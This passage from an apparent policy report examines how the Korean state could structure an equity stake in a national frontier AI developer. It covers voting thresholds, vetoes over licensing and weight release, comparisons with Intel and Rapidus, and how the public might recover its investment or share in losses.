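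A body can also qualify without any state shareholding if more than half of its income comes from government support. Capital from shareholders should not count as income, but a young venture with sales of 20 billion won and a 25 billion won research grant would qualify.

Designation would affect pay first. The stricter categories normally apply to bodies with at least 300 staff, 20 billion won of revenue and 3 billion won of assets. The government limits how fast their wage bill can grow, usually to a few percent a year, and must approve new posts.

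With the annual wage bill of 150 billion won assumed earlier, a 3% ceiling would allow 4.5 billion won in raises. If a foreign laboratory offered one researcher a billion won, matching the offer would use almost a sixth of the money for raises. The venture would soon lose people to employers with no such ceiling.

It would also move more slowly, because large new investments by these bodies generally need a feasibility study and their purchases follow public tender rules. These precautions are sensible for infrastructure such as motorways, but if an AI developer has to wait half a year for permission to order GPUs, its competitors may train the next model first.

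The government has accepted that the rules suit research badly. In January 2023 it released KAIST, Korea's leading science university, and three similar universities from public institution status so that they could recruit more freely. A year later it released the state science institutes, including ETRI. It would be odd to put the frontier venture under rules that the government had just lifted from ordinary laboratories.

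The minister does not have to designate every company that qualifies. KDB owned more than half of Daewoo Shipbuilding for several years before the Hanwha group took control in 2023, and the government never designated the shipbuilder. But KDB meant that rescue to be temporary, which makes it different from a company the state founds itself. If the ministry wants equal matching, it could ask the Assembly to exempt the venture by law, as the Act already does for the public broadcasters KBS and EBS. Otherwise investors will be relying on the minister not to designate the venture, and a later minister may decide to do so.

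### What the shares could decide in a vote

Shareholders take most decisions, including the election of directors, by ordinary resolution. Under the Commercial Act, an ordinary resolution needs more than half of the votes present, and the votes in favour must represent at least a quarter of all shares.

More serious decisions need a special resolution, which passes if at least two-thirds of the votes present and at least a third of all shares are in favour. These decisions include changing the company's articles, merging it, selling the whole business and dismissing a director before their term ends.

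Blocking a special resolution takes more than a third of the votes present. A shareholder with 29.9% can therefore block one only if less than 89.8% of the shares are represented at the meeting (three times the unrounded stake).

| State's share | When it can pass an ordinary resolution alone | When it can block a special resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | When any other shareholder stays away | Always |
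| 31.25% | Turnout below 62.5% | Turnout below 93.75% |
| 29.9% | Turnout below 59.9% | Turnout below 89.8% |
| 24.0%, after dilution | Never, because it holds less than a quarter of all shares | Turnout below 72.1% |

In a listed company, thousands of small shareholders don't vote, so a 29.9% stake is often enough to block a resolution. The frontier venture might have a dozen shareholders, nearly all of them large companies that would send someone to an important meeting. At full turnout, neither a 29.9% nor a 31.25% stake would give the state a veto.

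The state needs more than a third of the shares to have a veto that does not depend on turnout. It would hold that much only if private investors contributed less than 9.4 trillion won, twice the state's contribution. If they contributed the full 11 trillion, the state would stay below the designation line but would not have this veto, and the ministry would have to get one some other way.

If the state owned exactly 50%, any proposal that set it against the private investors would fail on a tied vote. This would apply to electing directors too, so the company could have trouble replacing its board just when its owners disagree about how to run it. The shareholders' agreement would need a way to break ties. Giving the chair a casting vote would work only if the two sides had agreed who appoints the chair.

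With less than 50% of the shares, the state might not elect any directors. The majority can normally fill every seat, because shareholders vote on each director separately. Under cumulative voting, each share instead carries as many votes as there are seats, and its owner can put them all on one or a few candidates. With seven seats, any holder of more than 25% can be sure of electing two directors. But an unlisted company's articles can exclude cumulative voting, so the state should agree on its board seats before it invests.

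Even a small stake gives the state some protection. A holder of 3% can inspect the company's accounts, call a shareholders' meeting and put proposals on its agenda. A holder of 1% can sue directors on the company's behalf. These rights help the state discover what the company did wrong, but usually after the fact.

### Vetoes that do not depend on the percentage

A golden share is a single share that lets its owner veto certain decisions, even if the owner holds little else of the company. The Commercial Act allows classes of shares that differ in dividends, voting rights and some other respects, but it does not allow a share with a veto. It also generally limits each share to one vote. Founders of some unlisted startups can hold shares with up to ten votes each, but that exception would not help the state.

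A company can also give a minority shareholder a veto by raising the majority it needs for particular decisions. KDB owned about 17% of General Motors' Korean subsidiary, whose articles required 85% of the shares to approve certain resolutions. In 2018 GM tried to move the subsidiary's research unit into a separate company without KDB's consent. The Seoul High Court suspended the decision because KDB's 17% was enough to block it. KDB agreed to the plan a few weeks later, after negotiating with GM.

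The frontier venture's articles could require approval from 80% of all shares to sell the model. The state could then block a sale with its 29.9% stake, or even with the 24.0% left after the dilution described earlier. If the threshold were 75%, the state would lose its veto once its stake fell to 24.0%. But the 80% threshold would also give a veto to any private shareholder with more than 20%. In a company with 15.7 trillion won of capital, that means anyone who invested more than 3.14 trillion won.

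A veto can expire before it is needed. KDB could also block GM's Korean subsidiary from selling a large part of its assets, but this right lapsed in October 2017, four months before GM announced that it would close its factory in Gunsan. The veto might not have saved the factory, but its expiry weakened KDB's position just before the largest dispute. The frontier project's most sensitive decisions may also come years after the investment, once the model works and a buyer wants it.

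A shareholders' agreement can be more precise, for example by giving the state two of seven board seats and requiring written consent before the company signs certain contracts. But it is hard to enforce. If a shareholder breaks a promise about how it will vote, the vote usually still counts and the state has to claim damages. Korea's Supreme Court held in 2023 that a company can validly promise one investor a right of prior consent, but only if special circumstances justify treating that investor differently. The partners should also write the most important rights into the articles.

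Some of the state's shares could also be non-voting, which might reassure private investors. The Commercial Act limits non-voting and restricted-voting shares to a quarter of the total. If the state owned 50 of the company's 100 shares and 25 of those were non-voting, it would have 25 of the 75 votes, one short of a guaranteed veto. The company probably would not escape designation either, because the state would still own half of it.

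Of these tools, only the funding contract can easily make the company act. A veto can stop the company from selling the model, but it cannot make the company test the model or offer it to a hospital. The contract can require both and set a penalty for refusing. Penalties are less effective once the company has spent the money, so the ministry would do well to make later payments or the use of state-owned GPUs conditional on the main duties.

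### The decisions that matter for a frontier model

The directors would normally decide whether to release the weights. Without a board seat or a right of consent, the state might learn of a release only on the day the files went online. Nobody can recall the files after that, which is a good reason to give the state a veto. The state might also want to force a release, since Dokpamo favoured open models. To do so, it could require the venture to publish each model a fixed time after replacing it with a better one. Shareholders could then earn money from the newest model while other companies used the older one for free.

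A foreign buyer could gain access to the model by buying new shares from the venture, existing shares from an investor, or an exclusive licence to the weights. Selling the whole business needs a special resolution, but an exclusive licence might need only the board's approval, even though it could be worth almost as much as the business. A veto should therefore cover licences and technology transfers as well as shares. The articles can also require board approval before any shareholder sells shares.

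The ministry has not decided whether to admit foreign investors. The Assembly could cap foreign ownership by law, as it has for telecom operators such as KT, where the limit is 49%.

The switch from grants to equity may also weaken an existing protection. Under Korea's industrial technology law, a company needs approval to export a "national core technology" that it developed with state research funding. If it used its own money, it only has to report the export, though the government can still stop it. If the government listed the model as a core technology, lawyers could dispute whether share capital counts as research funding. The contract could avoid this dispute by requiring approval in either case.

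If the armed forces are to use the model, the project will need, in addition to a veto, terms that settle who pays for a secure version and which uses the developer may refuse. Private investors will want to know what the project's national security role commits them to, and one with many foreign customers might decline to join if these terms were left until later.

서 reported that, according to officials, the budget for the public service AI for Everyone could serve about 10 million people a day. If the venture supplied the model, the state would want a low price as a customer and a high one as a shareholder. Suppose it owned 29.9% and obtained a discount of 100 won. It would bear about 30 won of the cost through its shares, and the private investors would bear the other 70. They would have good reason to object unless the contract had set the discount before they invested.

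Safety testing depends less on ownership. Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to assess and reduce the risks, regardless of how much of the company the state owns. The venture would probably reach that threshold quickly, in about 23 days if each of its 10,000 GPUs sustained an assumed 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

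As a shareholder, the state can ask for more than the law requires. The contract could let Korea's AI Safety Institute, a part of ETRI, test each model before release and could specify which results would delay the release. It is important to agree on those results early because, once a model is finished, every month of delay costs the state money too, and the science ministry, which enforces the AI Basic Act, might be tempted to accept a weaker test.

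Other Korean firms will care most about access to the model. Ko Byung-chul asked the government to publish its GPU allocation rules early, according to 김, and it could do the same with rules for access to the model. Without such rules, the anchor company might give its own services the newest version months before its competitors could buy it. A simple rule would require the venture to offer every Korean customer the same version on the same day, with discounts only for volume.

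Ko also wanted standard contracts and security systems so that smaller firms could share their data without losing trade secrets. A startup will hesitate to send its customers' data to a venture that its largest competitor helps run. The state's directors could insist on a separate data unit with outside audits. The state has a stronger interest in this than most private investors, because its goals for the whole economy depend on companies that own no shares in the venture.

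### Who would cast the state's vote

The ministry has not said who would exercise these rights. Korea's finance ministry generally oversees state property, but the ministry that runs a public fund normally oversees that fund's property. If the Future Response Fund bought the shares directly, the budget ministry would probably exercise the rights. If KDB or an investment fund held the shares, the bank or the fund's manager could vote instead.

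The science ministry understands the technology best, but it also pays for rival models, regulates AI and allocates radio spectrum to possible investors. KDB has more experience as a shareholder but is also close to the government. A private fund manager is further from politics but has less reason to care about military use or cheap access for universities. The state could let KDB vote on ordinary business and reserve a short list of security questions for ministers.

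The state also has to decide what role its directors should play. Directors owe a duty to the company and, since company law changed in 2025, to all its shareholders. An official on the board who simply carries out the ministry's instructions could breach that duty. The state would be safer nominating independent people to the board and using its vetoes openly as a shareholder.

Written rules matter because the official who votes the state's shares can come under pressure. In 2015 the National Pension Service (NPS), which invests Koreans' pension savings, voted for a disputed merger of two Samsung companies. The courts later found that the health minister, Moon Hyung-pyo, had abused his power to secure the fund's support, and he went to prison. Officials can refuse improper requests more easily if they have to record the reasons for every vote and any instructions from above. The Assembly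 could see those records soon after each meeting, with military details removed.

### What the United States and Japan negotiated

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded but not yet paid. It bought 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, when the market price was about $24.80. Existing shareholders therefore bore part of the cost of the government's stake through dilution.

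In its announcement, Intel described the government's stake as passive. The government got no board seat or special right to information, and it promised to vote with Intel's board except in limited cases. It also received a warrant that lets it buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if the company gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business within five years. The warrant makes such a sale more expensive for the other shareholders but does not forbid it.

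When the US government took shares in Intel, it gave up the rights to reclaim money and share in profits that came with its earlier grants. The Korean ministry could unknowingly make the same exchange if it assumed that owning shares made grant conditions unnecessary. A passive shareholder with no special conditions may have less influence than a grant-giver.

The promise to stay passive did not separate Intel from politics either. Two weeks before the deal, President Trump had publicly called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, who stayed after meeting Trump. Intel warned investors that the government's stake could harm its foreign business, which had brought in 76% of its revenue the year before. But private investment also came after the deal. Nvidia agreed in September to invest $5 billion at $23.28 a share, and by the end of the year Intel's shares traded at about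 $37.

Japan chose a different arrangement for Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make advanced chips. In February 2026 Rapidus announced 267.6 billion yen of new capital, with 100 billion (about $640 million) from the government and the rest from private companies. The Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, holds the state's shares. Rapidus is not listed, so there was no market price to compare with what the state paid.

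The Japanese government supplied more than a third of this money but took only about a tenth of the votes at first. Most of its shares carry no votes, but it can convert them to voting shares and take much more control if Rapidus gets into serious trouble. Even without converting them, it can block certain major decisions through a golden share, which Japanese law permits.

| | Intel | Rapidus |
|---|---|---|
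| State's investment | $8.9 billion | 100 billion yen |
| Ordinary votes | 9.9%, normally cast as the board recommends | About a tenth at first |
| Board | No seat for the state | The company's managers run the business |
| Special power | A right to buy more shares if Intel gives up control of its factories | A golden share, and non-voting shares that can gain votes |

The Rapidus terms fit a new venture better because the state's powers grow when the company is failing. Korea could copy many of these terms with convertible non-voting shares and a supermajority requirement in the articles of incorporation. The golden share would require a new law, and Korea's limit on non-voting shares would leave the state with more ordinary votes than Japan's government took.

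Intel and Rapidus are imperfect comparisons. Intel already had large revenues and thousands of shareholders, and Rapidus was receiving most of its public support as subsidies. Japan planned a total of about 2.9 trillion yen of support by fiscal 2027, so the 100 billion yen was a small part of it. The Korean ministry wants to put nearly all its money into shares at once, and it could use future subsidies for influence only if the Assembly approved them.

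### How much the state should control

The argument for state control starts with the size of the investment: the state would take a large part of the risk, and some mistakes would be irreversible. Bae told lawmakers that failure could have important effects on the economy and industry as a whole, as 서 reported. If ministers believe that, they are unlikely to let the company run out of money without intervening.

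But control does not guarantee good supervision. KDB was the largest shareholder of Daewoo Shipbuilding when its managers hid losses of around 5 trillion won in the early 2010s, more than the state plans to invest in the frontier project. The bank could influence appointments and had access to management, yet it did not stop the fraud. Officials with a vote still need reliable accounts and the expertise to question them.

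KT, the former state telephone company, shows the opposite danger. The government sold its last shares in 2002, but the National Pension Service (NPS) later became the largest shareholder, with about a tenth of the company. In December 2022 the KT board chose Ku Hyeon-mo for a second term as chief executive. The NPS criticised the selection as unfair, and Ku withdrew two months later. The board's next choice, Yoon Kyung-lim, also withdrew after criticism from the governing party. KT then had no permanent chief executive for five months.

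The NPS could argue that it was doing its job as an investor, since a board should not reappoint its own chief executive without a proper contest. But outsiders could not easily separate this objection from the government's wishes. A frontier developer would suffer more than a telephone company from five months without a leader, because its best researchers could find other work within days.

The pattern lasted longer at the steelmaker POSCO, where the state sold its last shares in 2000. Three successive chairmen, Lee Ku-taek, Chung Joon-yang and Kwon Oh-joon, then announced their resignations within a year of a new president taking office. There were other explanations for their early departures, including criminal investigations and poor results, so the timing does not prove that anyone ordered them out. Choi Jeong-woo broke the pattern by completing a second term in 2024. Still, few Korean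 executives would assume that politicians will stay out of a company because the state's stake is small.

The experience of the two companies suggests that a smaller state shareholding does not necessarily mean less interference, which weakens the simplest argument for a passive state. The government owned no shares directly in either company but had influence through regulation, the pension fund and its power to start investigations. It would have the same means of influence at the frontier venture whether it owned 29.9% or 50%. A smaller stake could even make interference worse if ministers used private phone calls to get what they could not win in a vote.

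The state would do better to stay passive in business decisions and hold strong rights over a few public questions. Managers would choose the researchers, design the model and set most prices. The company would need the state's approval to come under foreign control, grant an exclusive licence or release the weights of a model that failed an agreed safety test. The state would promise not to use these vetoes to bargain over jobs or the location of a data centre. If the company missed its targets badly or ran short of cash, the state could temporarily gain extra board seats.

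The venture needs a separate rule for appointing its chief executive, because KT and POSCO had the most trouble with that appointment. It could use an independent nominating committee and set a fixed term that does not follow the presidential calendar. The state could agree in writing to vote for the committee's candidate unless it published a specific reason not to, such as a conflict of interest. Politicians could still object, but the board could cite the agreement as a reason to disregard them.

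## How the public would be repaid, and who bears the loss if the model fails

Nam reported from the October briefing that the ministry chose equity so that the public could ultimately share in the returns. By 5 December the ministry had published neither a dividend policy nor a date by which the state would sell its shares. Bae gave lawmakers a different reason for the switch, the fear of favouritism, and 서's account of the minister's answers does not mention returns. Repayment may therefore be more a hope than a plan, and the state could enforce it only if the investment contract required it.

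Unless a source is named, the sums below are this report's calculations. They use about 1,350 won to the dollar.

### How the state could get money out

Dividends would probably take the longest to repay the public. A Korean company may pay them only from accumulated profits, so it must first make up its earlier losses. If the venture wrote off its 3.85 trillion won of GPUs evenly over five years, they would cost it 0.77 trillion won a year, and the power and staff estimated earlier would add about 0.2 trillion. After two years of development without sales, the company would have to earn back a loss of 1.9 trillion won before paying its first dividend. Other shareholders would also receive their share of any dividends, so with a 29.9% stake, the state would recover its 4.7 trillion won over ten years only if the company paid out almost 1.6 trillion a year.

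The state could sell its shares to another investor instead, but a stake of this size can be hard to sell. In 2023 the heirs of Kim Jung-ju, who founded the games company Nexon, paid their inheritance tax with 29.3% of the family's holding company, NXC. The government valued those shares at 4.7 trillion won, the same sum it now plans to invest in AI. It held two auctions that December, but nobody bid. NXC controlled a profitable business, but the family kept a majority, so a buyer would have paid trillions of won without gaining control.

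Contract terms can make a minority stake easier to sell. A tag-along right would let the state join any sale by the anchor company at the same price. A drag-along right would let the state force the other shareholders to sell with it, which would attract buyers who want the whole company. A put option would let the state require the private partners to buy its stake, but the same term helped drive bidders away from the National AI Computing Center. The venture itself could not safely promise to buy the state out, because Korea's Supreme Court has held that a company's promise to cover one shareholder's losses is void.

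A stock-market listing would give the shares a public price and many possible buyers. Since 2021 Korea's main exchange has accepted unprofitable companies if they are worth at least 1 trillion won. But the state could not sell all its shares on the first day without pushing the price down. In April 2025 KDB sold 4.3% of the shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean for about 1.06 trillion won, at a discount to the market price. The state would need more than four sales of that size to recover 4.7 trillion won.

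In a buy-back, the company purchases its own shares from the state. In 2025 the shipping line HMM, which had made enormous profits during the pandemic, spent 2.1 trillion won on its own shares and bought some of them from KDB. A company normally needs distributable profits for a buy-back too, so this would not repay the state if the venture lost money.

The state could also take its return in kind, for example as cheap access to the model for schools and hospitals. This could begin as soon as the model worked, even if the venture made no profit and nobody wanted to buy the shares. If the venture gave public users 100 billion won of free access a year for seven years, the total would be 0.7 trillion won, or 15% of the state's investment. The benefit would be smaller if those users could have downloaded a similar Chinese model for free.

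### Where the proceeds would go

If the Future Response Fund held the shares directly, dividends and sale proceeds would ordinarily return to it. Money Today's *'Fiscal Reservoir' New Future Response Fund Established* (2026) reports that under the government's August plan, returns on the fund's own investments would also accumulate there. That plan predates the final law, so the Act should determine whether this still holds. If KDB held the shares on its own account, the money would go to the bank first, and the state might receive it only later, as a dividend from KDB.

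No citizen would receive a payment under either arrangement. Money that returned to the fund could pay for its programmes or repay government bonds. If the state earned 3% a year for seven years, its profit would be 1.08 trillion won, equivalent to only about 21,000 won ($15) for each of Korea's 52 million people.

Repaying bonds is a useful benchmark for the investment. Financial News' *162 Trillion-Won Future Response Fund May Escape Parliamentary Control* (2026) reported the argument that excess tax revenue should reduce the national debt, which may approach 1,700 trillion won by 2030, before it pays for domestic investment. At 3% interest, repaying 4.7 trillion won of bonds would save 141 billion won a year with no risk. The venture has to return more than that or provide public benefits that make up the difference.

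### What the company would have to be worth

The state breaks even if its shares are eventually worth what it paid plus the interest it could have saved:

company value needed = state's money × (1 + yearly rate)^years ÷ state's share

At 3% a year, roughly Korea's ten-year borrowing rate in 2024 and 2025, 4.7 trillion won grows to 5.78 trillion in seven years. For the state's shares to be worth that much, the whole company must be worth 19.3 trillion won if the state owns 29.9%, or 11.6 trillion if it owns 50%.

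The company would have more money to work with if the state held the smaller stake, because private investors would have put in 11 trillion won rather than 4.7 trillion. As long as everyone pays the same price per share, the company must be worth 23% more than everyone paid in, whichever stake the state holds, because 3% a year compounds to 23% over seven years. The state's percentage therefore matters more for control than for this calculation.

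Issuing new shares raises the target further. The table adds one funding round of 3.85 trillion won, about the cost of replacing the GPUs, in which the state buys no shares.

| State's share at the start | Value needed with no new round (trillion won) | With a round at the original share price | With a round at half the original price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29.9% | 19.3 | 24.0 | 28.8 |
| 50% | 11.6 | 16.3 | 21.0 |

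A round at the original price dilutes the earlier shareholders' stakes, but the cash the company receives from new investors helps offset this. A round at half price hurts the earlier shareholders more, because they pay for the new investors' discount.

The 3% rate is also very lenient, because a lender to the Korean government takes almost no risk. For the state to earn 10% a year, still less than venture investors usually hope for, the company would have to be worth 30.6 trillion won if the state held 29.9% and 18.3 trillion if it held 50%, before any dilution. Alternatively, if the venture had an even chance of becoming worthless, a successful company would have to be worth twice the values in the second column for the state to break even on average at 3%. That would be 38.6 trillion won with the smaller stake and 23.1 trillion with the larger.

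Investors have valued some developers of open models at around the lower end of this range. In September 2025 the French company Mistral raised money at a valuation of 11.7 billion euros, or roughly 18.6 trillion won. The Chinese company MiniMax was worth more than $13 billion, or almost 18 trillion won, after its first day of trading in Hong Kong in January 2026. A value near 19 trillion won is therefore possible for a company that is not among the American leaders. But these two companies are survivors, and the state would recover its money only if it could sell its shares.

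### What the GPUs would be worth after a failure

If the model fails, the state's main protection is the assets the company can sell, which would mostly be GPUs. The next table shows the state's share of the GPUs' remaining value as they are written down in equal steps over five years. It counts only the GPUs bought with the state's money and assumes that the company has no debts.

| End of year | Value of the GPUs (trillion won) | State's part at 50% | State's part at 29.9% |
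|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.08 | 1.54 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 2.31 | 1.16 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After three years, the state could recover 16% of its 4.7 trillion won from these chips if it held a 50% stake, but only 10% if it held 29.9%. If the company had borrowed, its lenders would be repaid first. Assets bought with the private investors' money would add something, though these would probably be ageing chips too. The 0.8 trillion won of training data might bring in nothing, because data licences often prohibit resale.

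Market prices have not fallen in a straight line. In June 2025 Amazon's cloud business cut its list price for a server with eight H100 GPUs by 44%, less than two years after introducing it. That was slightly faster than the table assumes, since a five-year write-down would have removed about 38% by then. Prices then rose as demand caught up. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that renting an H100 on a one-year contract went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, even though the chip was more than three years old. Amazon also raised some of its prices for reserved GPUs by about 15% in January 2026.

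The table may therefore be too pessimistic if computing power is still scarce when the venture fails. Other companies would compete for its GPUs if it had built a poor model while the rest of the industry was booming, but if demand for AI had collapsed everywhere, many failed companies would be selling the same chips at once. A quick sale of 10,000 GPUs would also be difficult in Korea alone, and American export rules could limit who may buy them abroad.

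### Earning a return or giving the model away

A free model could help many Korean companies that own no shares in the venture. Once the developer has trained it, another copy costs almost nothing, so any price keeps out some users who would have benefited. Kim Dong-hwan, who heads the AI company 42Maru, told 김 that the government should judge its AI budget by how many companies AI helps grow and how much value they create in industry. By that standard, the venture could succeed without making a profit.

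The state would also get some of this value back through taxes. If it collected 20% of the extra profit that Korean companies make with the free model, they would have to earn an extra 29 trillion won over seven years for the tax to equal the 5.78 trillion won that the state needs. That is about 4.1 trillion won a year, less than 0.2% of Korea's annual economic output. The government has similarly justified the fund itself as a way to boost growth, according to Financial News' *6 Trillion Won in Cash-Like Support Programs Included in Future Response Fund* (2026).

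The case for charging starts with the free Chinese models that Korean firms can already use. If the frontier venture only came close to them, as Ryu hopes, much of the 4.1 trillion won a year would have come from the Chinese models anyway, and the extra benefit would be whatever Korean firms gained by switching. If the Korean weights were also free, foreign companies could download them without having paid for their development. The venture would also have less income to buy its next chips, so it would depend more on the Assembly after 2027.

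Developers of open models earn revenue, but it is small compared with the project's costs. The venture's chips, power and staff would cost about 0.97 trillion won a year on the assumptions above.

| Company | Revenue | Share of the venture's assumed yearly costs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | More than $400 million a year, at its rate in February 2026 | 56% |
| Z.ai (China) | 724 million yuan in 2025, about $100 million | 14% |
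| MiniMax | $79 million in 2025 | 11% |

All three were growing quickly, so newer figures should be higher. They also show that a company can publish weights and still find customers, since many businesses would rather pay for a hosted service than run a large model themselves. Mistral keeps some of its models closed, and Alibaba has published many versions of Qwen while selling access to its strongest ones.

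A mixed arrangement like these seems best for Korea too, but it leaves a difficult choice about whether to release the best model for free. If that model turns out mediocre, a release would cost shareholders little because few people would pay for it anyway. An excellent model would do the most good if released, but its release would also destroy the most revenue. The state and its partners are unlikely to agree on fair compensation once they know how good the model is. They could therefore agree in advance on a fixed delay before each release and a price the state would pay to have the weights published sooner. The Assembly could then decide whether an earlier release is worth that price.

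### Who would take the first loss

If all investors hold ordinary shares, they bear losses in proportion to their holdings. Preferred shares can change this by giving their holders the right to be repaid before other shareholders. Korean company law allows them, and startup investors commonly use them. The state can also agree to absorb the first losses, up to a limit, to persuade private investors to join.

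Suppose the state and private investors each put in 4.7 trillion won, and the company, which has no debts, is later sold for 4.7 trillion won, half of the total invested.

| Arrangement | State receives (trillion won) | Private investors receive (trillion won) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares for all | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| Preferred shares for the state only | 4.70 | 0 |
| Preferred shares for private investors only | 0 | 4.70 |
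| State absorbs losses up to 20% of the total, and the rest is shared | 1.76 | 2.94 |

In the last row, the total loss is 4.7 trillion won. The state absorbs the first 1.88 trillion alone, leaving it with 2.82 trillion of capital and the private investors with 4.7 trillion. They split the remaining loss in proportion to that capital, so the state loses another 1.06 trillion and the private investors lose 1.76 trillion.

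If private investors put in 11 trillion won and the state put in 4.7 trillion, a sale for half of the total invested would bring in 7.85 trillion. The state would get back 2.35 trillion if it held ordinary shares, or its full 4.7 trillion if it held preferred shares. In the second case, private investors would recover only 3.15 trillion of their 11 trillion. Few of them would agree to that unless the state accepted a smaller share of the profits.

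Private investors are more likely to ask for their own protection against losses. Korea has offered this before, in the New Deal fund that the government sold to small savers in 2021, where public money covered roughly the first 20% of losses. That made sense for households that could not examine each investment, but the case is weaker for telecom companies and banks, which can judge an AI developer at least as well as the ministry can.

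Protection would also weaken the state's best evidence of a fair share price. A private investor whose money comes back first has less reason to bargain over the price than one who expects to lose half of any failed investment, and might accept a valuation that is far too high. If the ministry must offer protection, it should cap the amount, ask for a larger part of the gains in return and have KDB estimate what the guarantee is worth. Otherwise the state could pay the same price per share as other investors and still get a worse deal.

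A grant involves no such bargaining, because the state bears the loss of money properly spent. Equity can reduce that loss, but only if the company has something left to sell. Ministers might also invest more to save a company they had described as vital, which is a larger danger than losing the first 4.7 trillion won. Private investors may count on such a rescue after Bae's warning about the consequences of failure. The ministry could state in the contract that it has no duty to invest again, and require an Assembly vote before it does.

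### What Korean state equity has earned before

The government set up the Korea Fund of Funds in 2005 to invest public money in private venture funds. Those it has wound up have made money on average. In December 2025 the Assembly effectively made the fund permanent. The Asia Business Daily's *Early-stage, Regional, and Deep Tech Companies* reports that Jeong Jinwook, the lawmaker who sponsored the change, said it laid a new foundation for a policy fund for which the government is responsible. A permanent fund can wait for a good moment to sell. The frontier project could do the same, but it could not spread its risk across many investments as the fund does.

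The Fund of Funds has also sometimes given up part of the state's profit to attract private money, either by covering a venture fund's first losses or by letting private investors buy the state's stake at an agreed price if the fund did well. These terms may bring more money to startups, but they mean that a venture fund's average return across all its investors overstates what the public earned.

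KDB's investments in single large companies have varied much more in value. KDB gave up about 60 million shares in Daewoo Shipbuilding without payment in 2016 as part of a rescue. In 2023 Hanwha bought control with 2 trillion won of new shares at 19,150 won each, and KDB kept a 28% stake. KDB sold 4.3% of the company in April 2025 at 81,650 won a share, more than four times the 2023 price, after two years under a private owner and in a strong market for ships. The sale recovered a good deal of money, but it doesn't show that the rescue as a whole was profitable.

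The state's investment in HMM turned out better. In 2021 KDB exchanged 300 billion won of the company's bonds for 60 million shares at 5,000 won each. At the 26,200 won a share that HMM paid in its 2025 buy-back, those shares were worth 1.57 trillion won. Shipping rates had soared during the pandemic, which nobody could have counted on when the state rescued HMM. KDB also held bonds first, so it could wait to see whether the company recovered before taking shares. A buyer of ordinary shares in a new AI developer would take the risk from the start.

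The state can recover all the money it invests and still earn a poor return. After the Asian financial crisis, its deposit insurer put about 12.8 trillion won into what became Woori Financial Group. By the time it sold its last shares in 2024, it had recovered 13.6 trillion, a cash profit of 6% over about 26 years. The money came back in stages, but even if the whole sum had been invested for only ten years, a 3% annual return would have required 17.2 trillion won. Any announcement that the state has "recovered its investment" should therefore include the dates.

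The cycle of investing, recovering and reinvesting that 정 reported in the 2027 research budget is easier to run with many regional projects, because some of them can return money each year. The frontier venture would probably return little until the state sold its shares, perhaps in the mid-2030s. The state would then have to choose how much of the proceeds to reinvest and how much to put toward the return the ministry promised the public. If it put everything into the next AI company, the public would have to wait longer for that return.
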